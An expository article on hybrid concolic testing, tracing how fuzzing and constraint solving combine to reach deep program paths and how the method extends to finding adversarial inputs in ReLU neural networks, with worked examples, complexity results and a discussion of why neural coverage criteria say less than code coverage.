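# Hybrid concolic testing of neural networks: finding adversarial inputs and the limits of coverage criteria

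## How do fuzzing and constraint solving reach deep paths in ordinary software?

Hybrid concolic testing looks for inputs that make a program fail by alternating between two methods. The faster method runs the program on very many random or randomly altered inputs. The slower one solves equations to work out what input would reach a part of the program that no test has reached. Majumdar and Sen named the technique in *Hybrid Concolic Testing* (2007), and security researchers now use its descendants to find flaws in compiled software. Other researchers have adapted it to neural networks, where the failure is a wrong classification instead of a crash. Both methods were first developed for testing ordinary programs, where it is easiest to see how they work.

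Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. The check needs an oracle, which is a rule for telling wrong output from right output. In security testing, the oracle is often just whether the program crashed. Choosing the inputs is harder. A test can expose a fault only if it executes the faulty line, so testers measure how much of the program their inputs have exercised. Each conditional statement has two outcomes, taken and not taken, and a common measure, branch coverage, is the share of all these outcomes that at least one test has produced. Researchers disagree about how closely coverage tracks the number of bugs found, but it is easy to measure and shows which outcomes no test has produced.

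Take a small invented function in C:

```
void process(int x, int y) {
    if (x == 73921) {
        if (y > 2 * x)
            crash();
    }
}
```

Both arguments are 32-bit integers, so each has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. A random `x` passes the first check once in 4.3 billion tries, so at 10,000 runs per second the expected wait is about five days. The second check is easy to pass, because almost half of all values of `y` are larger than 147,842. In *DART*, Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen give the same odds for the condition `x == 10` and note that random testing usually leaves much of a program uncovered.

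Fuzzing is random testing of this sort at high speed, and most modern fuzzers add feedback. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as the open-source AFL, starts from one or more ordinary sample inputs, called seeds. It copies a seed, flips some bits or overwrites some bytes, and runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the program record each branch taken. If the altered copy takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it.

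Coverage feedback matters most when one check follows another. Suppose the second condition in `process` were also an equality, say `y == 5150`. Pure random testing would have to guess both numbers in the same run, which would take some 58 million years on average at 10,000 runs per second. A fuzzer that has kept an input with the right `x` only has to find the right `y`. If its mutations leave `x` unchanged, finding both values takes about ten days on average. The feedback doesn't help the fuzzer solve a single equality, because every wrong value takes the same branch. The value 73,920 misses by only one, but it produces the same coverage as the value 5.

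Symbolic execution instead analyzes the program with symbols in place of input values, so `x` stays an unknown and `2 * x` becomes a formula. Each conditional adds a condition on the unknowns, and the conditions along one route through the program make up its path constraint. For the route to `crash()`, the path constraint is x = 73921 and y > 2x. The analysis tool passes this to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. Software testers mostly use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine true-or-false logic with rules for integers, bit strings and other kinds of data. An SMT solver can solve a constraint this simple almost instantly.

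Purely symbolic execution has trouble with real programs because it needs a formula for everything the program does on the way to the check. *CUTE*, by Sen, Marinov and Agha, describes maintaining and solving exact constraints for large or complex code as computationally intractable.

### Run, record, negate, solve, rerun

Concolic testing avoids part of this difficulty by running the program on actual values while it collects the formulas. Sen and colleagues say "concolic" is short for cooperative concrete and symbolic execution. Their tool and DART, both from 2005, use the same loop.

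The first run of `process` uses arbitrary values, say x = 12 and y = 500. The program takes the "not equal" side of the first conditional, so the path constraint is x ≠ 73921. The tester negates that condition and passes the result, x = 73921, to the solver. The second run uses the solver's value for `x` and keeps the old `y`. The program now passes the first check but fails the second, since 500 is less than 147,842. The recorded path constraint is x = 73921 and y ≤ 2x. The tester negates the last condition and solves again, which gives, for instance, y = 147843. The third run crashes, so the tester needs three runs and two solver calls to reach a crash that took five days of guessing.

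The formulas also follow values through function calls. In an example from Godefroid and colleagues, a function aborts if `x` and `y` differ and `f(x)` equals `x + 10`, where `f` doubles its argument. Their tool starts with x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, traces the call, and records the failed condition as 2x ≠ x + 10. Solving the negated condition gives x = 10, and the second run reaches the abort.

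A tester also has to decide which condition to negate when a path has hundreds of them. DART records which conditions have been tried both ways and always negates the last one that has not, which amounts to a depth-first search of the tree of all executions. If the search ends and DART never had to approximate a formula, it has covered every path that any input can follow, which random testing can never guarantee. In oSIP, an open-source library that implements an internet telephony protocol, DART found ways to crash 65% of about 600 externally visible functions.

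CUTE extended the loop to inputs that contain pointers, which matter in C because much of a program's data sits in linked structures. One of its examples takes a number and a pointer to a list cell, and fails only if the number is positive, the pointer is not null, the cell holds twice the number plus one, and the cell points to itself. CUTE reaches this failure in four inputs: a null pointer, then a cell with an arbitrary value, then a cell with the right value, then the same cell pointing to itself. To keep the solving fast, CUTE reduces pointer conditions to equalities and inequalities between symbols. Sen and colleagues report that it found a segmentation fault and an infinite loop in SGLIB, a C library of data structures used in a commercial product.

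Running on actual values also lets the tester replace an expression the solver can't handle with the value it had in that run, which is called concretisation. DART's solver handles only linear arithmetic, so it can't handle a product of two unknowns. Suppose the program tests whether `y == x * x`, and the current run has x = 6 and y = 500. The run has already computed x * x as 36, so the tester records the constraint y ≠ 36, negates it, and solves. The next run has x = 6 and y = 36 and takes the new branch.

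Substituting concrete values has drawbacks. If the program tests whether `x * x == 49`, substitution leaves 36 ≠ 49, which has no unknown for the solver to adjust, so the test passes only if a run happens to choose a suitable `x`. The substituted value can also become outdated. If a later condition leads the solver to change `x` to 10, the old requirement y = 36 no longer corresponds to the path that produced it, and the next run may follow a different path than planned. DART detects the mismatch, abandons that search and starts again from new random values. It also sets a flag to show that it can no longer guarantee it has covered every path.

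### Too many paths

Even with a perfect solver, a program can have too many paths to explore, a problem called path explosion. A program with n independent conditionals in a row has 2ⁿ paths, so twenty conditionals give about a million paths and forty give about a trillion. A loop whose number of iterations depends on the input adds more paths with every iteration. Depth-first search handles this badly because it can spend its whole budget on variations near the end of the first path it tried.

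In *Heuristics for Scalable Dynamic Test Generation*, Burnim and Sen (2008) tested search strategies on Vim 5.7, a text editor with 150,000 lines of C and 39,166 branches, of which they estimated that tests could reach about 23,400. With 20 symbolic characters as input, their two best strategies covered nearly a fifth of all the branches in two to three hours, but that was still only a third of the reachable ones. One strategy favours branches close to uncovered code in the program's control-flow graph, which shows which statements can follow which, and the other picks branches at random. Search order also mattered on grep, a smaller search tool, where both strategies did better than depth-first search for the same number of runs.

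### Alternating the two

Random testing can take a program through thousands of steps with very little computation, but it gets past only the checks that many inputs would pass. Concolic testing can get past checks that very few inputs would pass, but its search slows down before it gets far from its starting point.

Majumdar and Sen's remedy is to alternate random testing with concolic search. Random testing runs first, until a set number of steps has passed without new coverage. The tester then starts a concolic search from the program's current state. Once that search finds an input that reaches new code, random testing resumes from the new position. In a text editor, for example, a few thousand random keystrokes might leave several files open and a command half typed. A concolic search from the program's first instruction would take a very long time to reach that state, but a search that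 starts there may need to find only the few characters that complete a valid command.

Later tools replaced plain random testing with coverage-guided fuzzing. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen et al., 2016) describes a program as a set of compartments separated by narrow checks. Within a compartment, the program processes general input, such as a user's name, for which many values are valid. The checks between compartments require specific input, such as a command word or a magic number (a fixed constant that identifies the type of a file or message). Driller runs the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL until it stops finding new paths. It then traces AFL's inputs symbolically, solves for inputs that would take the branches none of them took, and returns these to AFL as seeds.

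One test program simulates an electrical design service. Its first check requires a 32-bit number to be either 13980 or 809110, and the fuzzer AFL stalled there after finding 58 basic blocks (stretches of code with no branch inside them). The solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon stalled again at another constant, and after the solver supplied it, AFL found 271 more blocks by itself. A third round of solving passed the checks on individual circuit components and opened 74 further blocks. AFL then triggered the crash by ordinary mutation in this newly reached code, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

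The full trial covered 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated bug-finding contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each program had a limit of 24 hours. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 of the programs, and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, including six that neither method crashed alone.

The solver produced few inputs, but in some programs they let the fuzzer do most of the exploring through mutation, which takes little computation. Of the 58 programs that fuzzing failed to crash, the fuzzer got stuck on 41. The solver produced 101 new inputs for 13 of those and none for the other 28. Before the first solver call in those 13 programs, the fuzzer had found 28% of the transitions between blocks that were eventually discovered. The solver's inputs added 15%, and later fuzzing from those inputs added the remaining 57%.

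The comparison was not quite fair because Driller had more hardware. Each program had four processor cores for fuzzing, and Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 more for solving. *To DARPA, re CGC! CC*, a post by dave on the Dailydave mailing list, quotes a 2018 rerun on 232 contest programs by a researcher who posts as Zardus. AFL crashed 106 programs with six cores, and 111 when two of the six ran Driller instead. With equal numbers of cores, then, the solver still helped, but the gain was a modest 5% or so, against 13% in the original trial. Both sides of the rerun also had a dictionary of likely constants for the fuzzer to insert, which may have given AFL some of the magic numbers that it would otherwise have needed a solver to find.

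Contest programs are small, and Driller's approach scaled poorly to larger ones. Yun, Lee and colleagues found in *QSYM* that the bottleneck was slow emulation, not the number of paths or the solver. They timed two standard symbolic execution engines on simple checksum programs, with each engine following one path and solving no constraints. KLEE ran about 3,000 times slower than the program itself, and angr, the engine inside Driller, ran more than 321,000 times slower. Both engines translate machine code into a simpler intermediate language and then emulate whole blocks of it, although only about 30% of the instructions in those blocks need symbolic treatment. QSYM works on the machine instructions directly and emulates only the ones that depend on the input.

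QSYM also gives up some exactness. In the Unix utility `file`, which identifies file types, an early routine tests whether a character is in the printable range, from 0x20 up to but not including 0x7f, and a later one tests whether the same character equals 0x7f. A run on a printable character yields a path constraint that contains the first condition. Adding the second makes the constraint unsatisfiable, so an exact tester finds no input. But the program reaches the second test whatever the outcome of the first. QSYM therefore solves only part of such a constraint, here the equality with 0x7f, and has the fuzzer run the resulting input to see whether it makes progress. A wrong guess wastes one fast execution. This makes sense only in a hybrid tool, where the fuzzer can discard the failures.

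QSYM reached better code coverage than Driller on 104 of the same 126 contest programs and tied on five. Perhaps more tellingly, Yun and colleagues used QSYM on a single workstation to find 13 previously unknown bugs in eight widely used programs, including the video tool ffmpeg. OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service that runs on hundreds of servers, had already tested these programs heavily.

### When a solver call is worth its price

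All of these tools need a rule for when to switch from fuzzing to constraint solving. Switching when coverage stalls is a reasonable rule of thumb, and *Towards concolic testing for hybrid systems* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2016) supports it with a calculation of the computing effort involved. The paper's hybrid systems are heating controllers, water treatment plants and similar machinery, in which software switches between modes while temperatures or water levels change continuously, but the same reasoning applies to programs.

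Let t be the time one random run takes, s the time one solver call takes, and q the probability that a random run reaches something new. Guessing takes 1/q runs on average, so its expected time is t/q. Guessing is faster when t/q is less than s, so solving is worthwhile only for checks that random inputs rarely pass. In `process`, suppose t is 0.0001 seconds and s is one second, which favors the fuzzer. For the check `x == 73921`, guessing takes about 430,000 seconds, compared with one second for solving. For `y > 2 * x`, guessing takes about 0.0002 seconds, and a solver call would take about 5,000 times as long.

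Nobody knows q in advance, so Kong and colleagues estimate it from the runs so far. If n runs from a given point have reached something new and m have not, their estimate is (n + 1)/(m + n + 2). When every run from a point has failed, the estimate is 1/(m + 2), and under the rule the tester switches to the solver once t(m + 2) reaches s, which is when the failed runs have taken about as long as one solver call would. A fixed stall limit is a cruder version of the same policy that ignores how long solving takes.

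Constraint solving can be the slowest part of the search. Kong and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially with formula length on their systems, which involve differential equations. They compared four methods on four systems with a ten-minute limit. Both methods that solved for an entire path ran out of time on all four systems. A version that solved for only the next step, starting from a state that random sampling had already reached, found a violation in every system. It took 4 seconds on a navigation problem where random sampling took 92, and 29 seconds on a traffic model where random sampling found nothing. On the water treatment plant the gap was much smaller, 65 seconds against 102. In *Towards Optimal Concolic Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) did a corresponding analysis for programs, defining the best strategy in terms of path probabilities and the time needed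 to solve constraints. Computing that strategy exactly is too complex to be practical, but their greedy approximation often beat existing rules of thumb on a set of C programs.

Real code contains both branches that random inputs pass easily and branches they almost never pass. *S2F* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each from libxml2, a library that reads XML files. One branch requires a 32-bit value to be at least 128, and the fuzzer AFL passed it within two seconds. Another requires nine consecutive characters to spell `<!DOCTYPE` and a 32-bit variable to equal 1. Together these conditions fix 72 + 32 = 104 bits, so a random attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁴. AFL failed to pass this branch in three hours, but the SMT solver Z3 solved it almost instantly.

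A third branch in the same library, which a random attempt passes with probability 2⁻⁵⁶, guards a large region of code with many routes through it. One solution lets the fuzzer reach the region, but most mutations of that solution break the narrow condition and no longer reach it. Wang and colleagues therefore draw many different solutions to the same path constraint, which takes more computation than solving once but less per input. QSYM and its successors skip a branch if an earlier input has already covered it, even when a new input arrives there by a different route. This saved time when engines were slow, but Wang and colleagues found that faster engines had made it unnecessary. In SymCC, a faster successor, the symbolic engine was idle 56% of the time, waiting for the fuzzer to send seeds. S2F uses the idle time to explore the skipped branches. Across 15 real programs, it improved coverage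 by 6.14% over the best earlier tool and found 32.6% more crashes.

Even a single path constraint can be split between solving and random guessing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Concolic Testing*, give the example of a path that requires x⁷ ≥ 0 and y = 0, where `x` is a floating-point number. The seventh power is very hard for a solver, but a random `x` satisfies the inequality half the time. The equality is easy to solve and very hard to satisfy by guessing. With a 30-second limit per query, KLEE explored one of the program's four paths, and without a limit it needed 219 seconds to explore all four. Using the solver to find `y` and random generation to find `x` took one second. On numerical libraries with many such conditions, the method raised statement coverage by an average of 36.89% over an earlier optimised combination of the two techniques. It gained nothing on FDLIBM,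 a mathematics library whose conditions are mostly linear, because a solver could handle almost all of them.

Some checks defeat both fuzzing and constraint solving. A condition on a checksum or a regular expression may be too narrow to guess and too awkward to express as a formula. In Python, a call to a library function often returns a plain value without its formula, so the solver has no record that a later branch depended on the input. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) describes ConcoLixir, a tool that adds a large language model as a third source of inputs. The model reads the source code and proposes seeds before the search begins. After that, the tool calls it only when the solver fails or when coverage has stopped growing. The model writes concrete inputs, such as a plausible date or a well-formed JSON file, rather than solving constraints. The concolic engine then runs each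 input and collects new constraints from the path it takes.

Adding a language model to the engine raised average line coverage by 8.6 percentage points on 22 functions written for the evaluation, 15.1 points on 22 functions from real projects and 17.0 points on 75 library functions. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small one from 2024, and the whole evaluation cost $1.63 in fees. How much of the gain comes from the combination depends on the code. On the library functions, the model's initial seeds reached 77.3% coverage without any concolic search, and the full system reached 78.7%. On the functions from real projects, the seeds alone reached 61.9%, the solver alone 57.0%, and the two together 72.2%. But on three functions with conditions the solver could already handle, using the model too early lowered coverage by 12.5 to 23 points, because its seeds changed the order of the search and used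 up part of a fixed budget.

### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and produces a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. An adversarial input is an input close to a correctly classified one that the network classifies differently, for instance a photograph of a cat with a slight change in shading that the network labels as a dog. Two measures of closeness are common. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all positions i. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. On a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255,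 raising every pixel by 3 gives an L-infinity distance of 3 and an L0 distance of 784, while turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 255 and an L0 distance of 1. A tester sets a limit on one of these distances, called a perturbation budget, and looks for a change of label within it. The most common method is a gradient attack, which uses calculus to find, from the network's weights, the direction that most increases the network's error, and then changes the input in that direction. It uses neither a coverage count nor a solver.

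## What counts as an execution path in a neural network?

In the function `process`, an input's path was the list of outcomes at the `if` statements, and a fuzzer kept any mutant that added a new outcome. A neural network gives a fuzzer almost no such outcomes to record. The program that runs the network works through the layers in turn, each with its own table of weights. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, point out that many of the branches in this code depend on the sizes of the tables, which are the same for every input. The program will therefore often run the same lines in the same order for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a dog.

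A tester learns little from a neural network's code coverage. In most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), one randomly picked input executed all of the code but activated fewer than a tenth of the neurons, the units that compute the weighted sums. A fuzzer such as AFL would therefore keep its first seed and almost nothing else. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a network differs from an ordinary program in that every test runs almost every neuron, and the network's behaviour changes because the neurons produce different values. A tester therefore has to look for something like a path in those values.

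### Treating each neuron as a branch

A neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, then adds a constant called the bias. It passes the sum through an activation function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Libraries usually compute this without branching, but Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that it can just as well be an `if` statement. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a whole network into a program in which every neuron looks roughly like this:

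```
u = bias;
for (j = 0; j < m; j++)
    u = u + weight[j] * input[j];
if (u > 0)
    output = u;
else
    output = 0;
```

The translated program computes the same function as the network, but different inputs can take different paths through it. An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input, and it serves as the execution path.

A small invented network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

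```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
s  = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1
```

The class is A if s is positive and B otherwise. The possible inputs fill a square. The first ReLU switches along one diagonal, x1 = x2, and the second along the other, x1 + x2 = 1. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern.

| h1 | h2 | Triangle | Formula for s | Where the class is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
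| on | off | bottom | x1 − x2 + 0.1 | nowhere |
| on | on | right | 2.1 − x1 − 3·x2 | x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 2.1 |
| off | on | top | 2.1 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.05 |
| off | off | left | 0.1 | nowhere |

Within each triangle, s is a linear formula (strictly an affine one, since it includes a constant). The same holds for a ReLU network of any size. Once the pattern is settled, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and weighted sums of linear formulas are still linear. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this with a matrix D for each layer, which has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. With two hidden layers, weights W and biases b, the output is

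W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which multiplies out to one matrix times x plus a constant. As *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) puts it in computational terms, inputs with the same pattern follow the same path and go through the same function.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary. A later-layer neuron's boundary is flat within each region that the earlier layers create, and bends only where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary.

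### Constraints for a solver

Because everything within a pattern is linear, a tester can describe it to a solver exactly. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, give each neuron two variables, u for its value before the ReLU and v for its value after it. The constraints for neuron i in layer k are:

- u(k,i) = Σⱼ w(j,i) · v(k−1,j) + b(k,i), whichever state the neuron is in
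- u(k,i) ≥ 0 and v(k,i) = u(k,i), if the neuron is on
- u(k,i) < 0 and v(k,i) = 0, if the neuron is off

Any input that satisfies all of these constraints has the chosen pattern. A linear programming solver, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find such an input efficiently. It can also look for the one nearest to the seed. For the L-infinity distance, the tester adds a variable d, requires every input value to stay within d of the corresponding seed value, and minimises d. Euclidean distance doesn't fit this scheme because it involves squares. L0 distance doesn't fit either, and Sun and colleagues use a different optimisation method for it.

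DeepCheck handles L0 by concretisation, treating one or two pixels as unknowns and leaving the others at their actual values. Even so, Gopinath and colleagues report that building the path constraint for a single image could take a long time, and that solving it for one unknown pixel could be difficult for an SMT solver. The constraints were simple in principle but very long, and the solver had to parse and simplify them all.

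To negate a condition in a program, the tester keeps the conditions before it and drops those after it. Negation works in much the same way in a network, where the order comes from the layers. To switch on a neuron in layer k, Sun and colleagues keep the states of all neurons in earlier layers, reverse that neuron's state, and leave the remaining neurons unconstrained, since they don't affect it.

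An input that reaches a new pattern may still get the seed's label. A tester can run the new input and compare its label with the seed's, as Sun and colleagues do, or add a constraint requiring some other class to score at least as high as the original one. The second option needs a complete pattern, because the scores depend on every layer. DeepCheck uses the second option but searches only the seed's own pattern.

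### Solving for a label flip

In the two-neuron network, the seed (0.6, 0.3) gives weighted sums of 0.3 and −0.1, so h1 is on and h2 is off, which gives s = 0.4 and class A. The path constraint is x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0.

The tester first looks for a flip within this pattern. Here s = x1 − x2 + 0.1, and the path constraint keeps x1 − x2 above zero, so s is always above 0.1. Adding s ≤ 0 therefore makes the constraints unsatisfiable. A search confined to the seed's pattern, such as DeepCheck's, would stop here.

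Next, the tester negates the condition on h2, which becomes x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0. The nearest input that satisfies it is (0.65, 0.35), only 0.05 from the seed. But h2 is just reaching its switching point there, so s is still 0.4 and the class is still A. To get a flip, the tester has to add the label condition, using the formula for the new pattern:

```
minimise    d
subject to  |x1 − 0.6| ≤ d  and  |x2 − 0.3| ≤ d
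            x1 − x2 ≥ 0                 (h1 stays on)
            x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0             (h2 is now on)
            2.1 − x1 − 3·x2 ≤ 0         (class B)
            0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
```

Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities. At the seed, x1 + 3·x2 is 1.5, and it must reach 2.1. Changing each input by at most d can add at most 4d, which happens when both inputs rise by d, so the smallest possible d is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The solution is (0.75, 0.45), where h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0.2 and s = 0, so the network assigns it to class B.

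The seed's own formula does not point to this solution, because s falls when x1 decreases within the bottom triangle, but the nearest flip requires x1 to increase.

With only two ReLUs, the tester can also solve the two remaining patterns. The nearest class B point in the top triangle is 0.225 away, and the left triangle has none. Together, the four answers prove that no change smaller than 0.15 flips the label, which is the kind of result a verifier aims for. Random guessing would find a flip quickly if larger perturbations were allowed. When both inputs can move by up to 0.2, about one random input in 24 is in class B. At 0.16 it is about one in 384, and at exactly 0.15 only a single corner point remains. The solver is worth calling when successful inputs are rare, as in Kong and colleagues' rule for ordinary systems.

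### How many patterns are there?

Path explosion affects networks too. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Many of these combinations are infeasible, meaning that no input produces them. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) works through the symbolic execution of a small network whose first layer computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. These can't both be positive, so no input makes both neurons pass on a positive value. Feasibility also depends on the number of inputs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a classical formula for how many pieces n flat boundaries can cut a space of k dimensions into:

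C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For two ReLUs and two inputs this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so all the combinations can occur. Ten ReLUs in one layer with two inputs have at most 56 feasible patterns out of 1,024, and a hundred have at most 5,051 out of about 10³⁰.

With more layers, the number of feasible activation patterns depends on the weights. Serra and colleagues give a network with two inputs and six ReLUs that has 20 feasible patterns out of 64. Another two-input, six-ReLU network, from Stargalla and colleagues, has only seven, and two of those occur only when the second input is exactly zero. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) excludes such patterns from its set of realizable patterns, and a tester would lose little by doing the same.

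For images, the number of inputs barely limits the number of feasible patterns. When a layer has no more neurons than there are inputs, the formula gives the full 2ⁿ, so a first layer of 100 neurons with 784 input pixels may have 2¹⁰⁰ feasible patterns. Restricting the pixels to a small perturbation budget rules out some of them, but how many depends on the network and the seed.

Hanin and Rolnick studied the typical number of patterns instead of the maximum. For networks with random weights, they proved that the average number per unit volume of input space is at most (Tn)ᵏ/k!, where n is the number of neurons, k is the number of inputs and T is a constant that does not grow with n. The bound applies when there are at least as many neurons as inputs and, unlike the maximum, doesn't grow exponentially with depth. They then trained small networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of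 handwritten digits, and counted the patterns on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started close to n²/2 and changed little during training. For 60 neurons, n²/2 is 1,800, while there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) on/off combinations. But the bound grows as nᵏ, so the small counts on two-dimensional slices don't make it practical to enumerate the patterns over all 784 pixels.

Counting the feasible patterns can be impractical. Stargalla and colleagues prove that an exact count is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, so a fast method would also quickly count the solutions to a huge range of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A tester can count the patterns that a test suite has reached, but in general can't work out what share of the feasible patterns that is.

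### Finding the right pattern

Testers rarely need every pattern. They usually want to know whether any input within the budget produces a certain output. Linear programming answers this efficiently within one pattern, so the hard part is choosing the pattern. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving the hardest problems with this property. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

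An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues treated the input itself as the answer to check, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that the proof set no limit on how many digits the input might need. They instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the answer, because only a linear program remains once the pattern is given. This also makes the problem tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

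The network problem is NP-hard because ReLUs can imitate logic. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then 1 − x means "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. To force each input x to be 0 or 1, the construction requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to equal ε, for a small ε. Between 0 and 1, this happens only at the two ends. An input that gives all the required outputs is then a solution to the logic problem, so a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve 3SAT quickly. The network problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

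Going through all the linear pieces of a network can be slow even when it has few inputs. For L layers, n hidden neurons and k inputs, the time grows roughly as n to the power (L − 1)k. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in general if 3SAT requires exponential time, so for a fixed number of layers the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

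These theorems concern the worst case. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and bias to examine mathematically whether the hard networks depend on weights that happen to line up exactly. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian notes that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. A concolic tester avoids the worst case by choosing one pattern near a seed, solving it and moving on, so its failure to find a flip proves nothing about the patterns it skipped.

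### Where the comparison with programs breaks down

The method depends on activation functions made of straight pieces. Besides the ReLU, these include the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, also fits, as a branch with more than two outcomes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the sigmoid and tanh functions among the popular alternatives, but these are smooth curves with no switching point. They therefore give no on-off pattern to record, and a condition such as s ≤ 0 becomes an inequality with exponentials. Gopinath and colleagues kept to ReLUs partly because they considered solvers for such constraints poorly developed.

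Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, also produces nonlinear constraints. This is not a problem at the end of a classifier, because softmax does not change which score is highest, and DeepCheck uses the scores before softmax. But Transformers, the design behind most language models, also use softmax in their attention layers, and later layers depend on its exact values. A tester therefore has to approximate softmax in those layers or work around it.

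Even for ReLU networks, the linear formulas describe ideal arithmetic. Odena and Goodfellow note that real computers round their results, so the running software is not exactly linear. In the two-neuron network, evaluating s from left to right at (0.75, 0.45) in standard double-precision arithmetic gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. Because this is positive, the program outputs A, and the solver's solution fails to flip the answer. Requiring s ≤ −0.001 avoids the problem and moves the solution only from 0.15 to 0.15025, but a tester still has to run every solution on the real network.

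A deeper difference is that a pattern doesn't reflect a programmer's intention. The condition `x == 73921` is in `process` because someone wanted the program to treat that value differently, so testers have some reason to expect that inputs on the same path will behave alike and that one test can represent many. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that adversarial inputs break this assumption. In the two-neuron network, (0.65, 0.36) and (0.75, 0.45) have the same pattern, but the first belongs to class A and the second, in exact arithmetic, to class B. Four tests, one in each triangle, can therefore cover every path without producing class B as an output.

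A new activation pattern also doesn't have to mean new behaviour. The seven patterns in the example from Stargalla and colleagues produce only three different output formulas, so some paths share a formula. Training determines where the ReLUs switch, and no one decided what the network should do on either side of those points.

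## How is coverage defined for a neural network, and why does it say less than code coverage?

A coverage criterion is a list of test requirements, and a test suite's coverage score is the share of those requirements it meets. For a program, the requirements can be lines of code or branch outcomes, which a tester can find in the source code. A neural network has no such ready-made list, so researchers have proposed more than a dozen criteria since 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject and describes the assumption behind them, that a suite is more likely to expose errors if it exercises more of a network's behaviour. This assumption comes from testing ordinary software, where it is backed by a guarantee.

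### What code coverage guarantees

A test can expose a fault only if it executes the faulty line, so ten million tests of `process` with x ≠ 73921 provide no evidence about the call to `crash()`. A coverage report marks that line as unexecuted, so the tester knows the suite could not have exposed a fault there. Some safety standards require full coverage for this reason. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires tests to execute every statement of software at two criticality levels.

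Code coverage can show that a line was never tested, but not that a tested line is correct. A line such as `average = total / count` can run correctly in a thousand tests and still fail the first time `count` is zero. And if a programmer forgot to write a check, a coverage report can't reveal the omission, because there is no line to mark as unexecuted.

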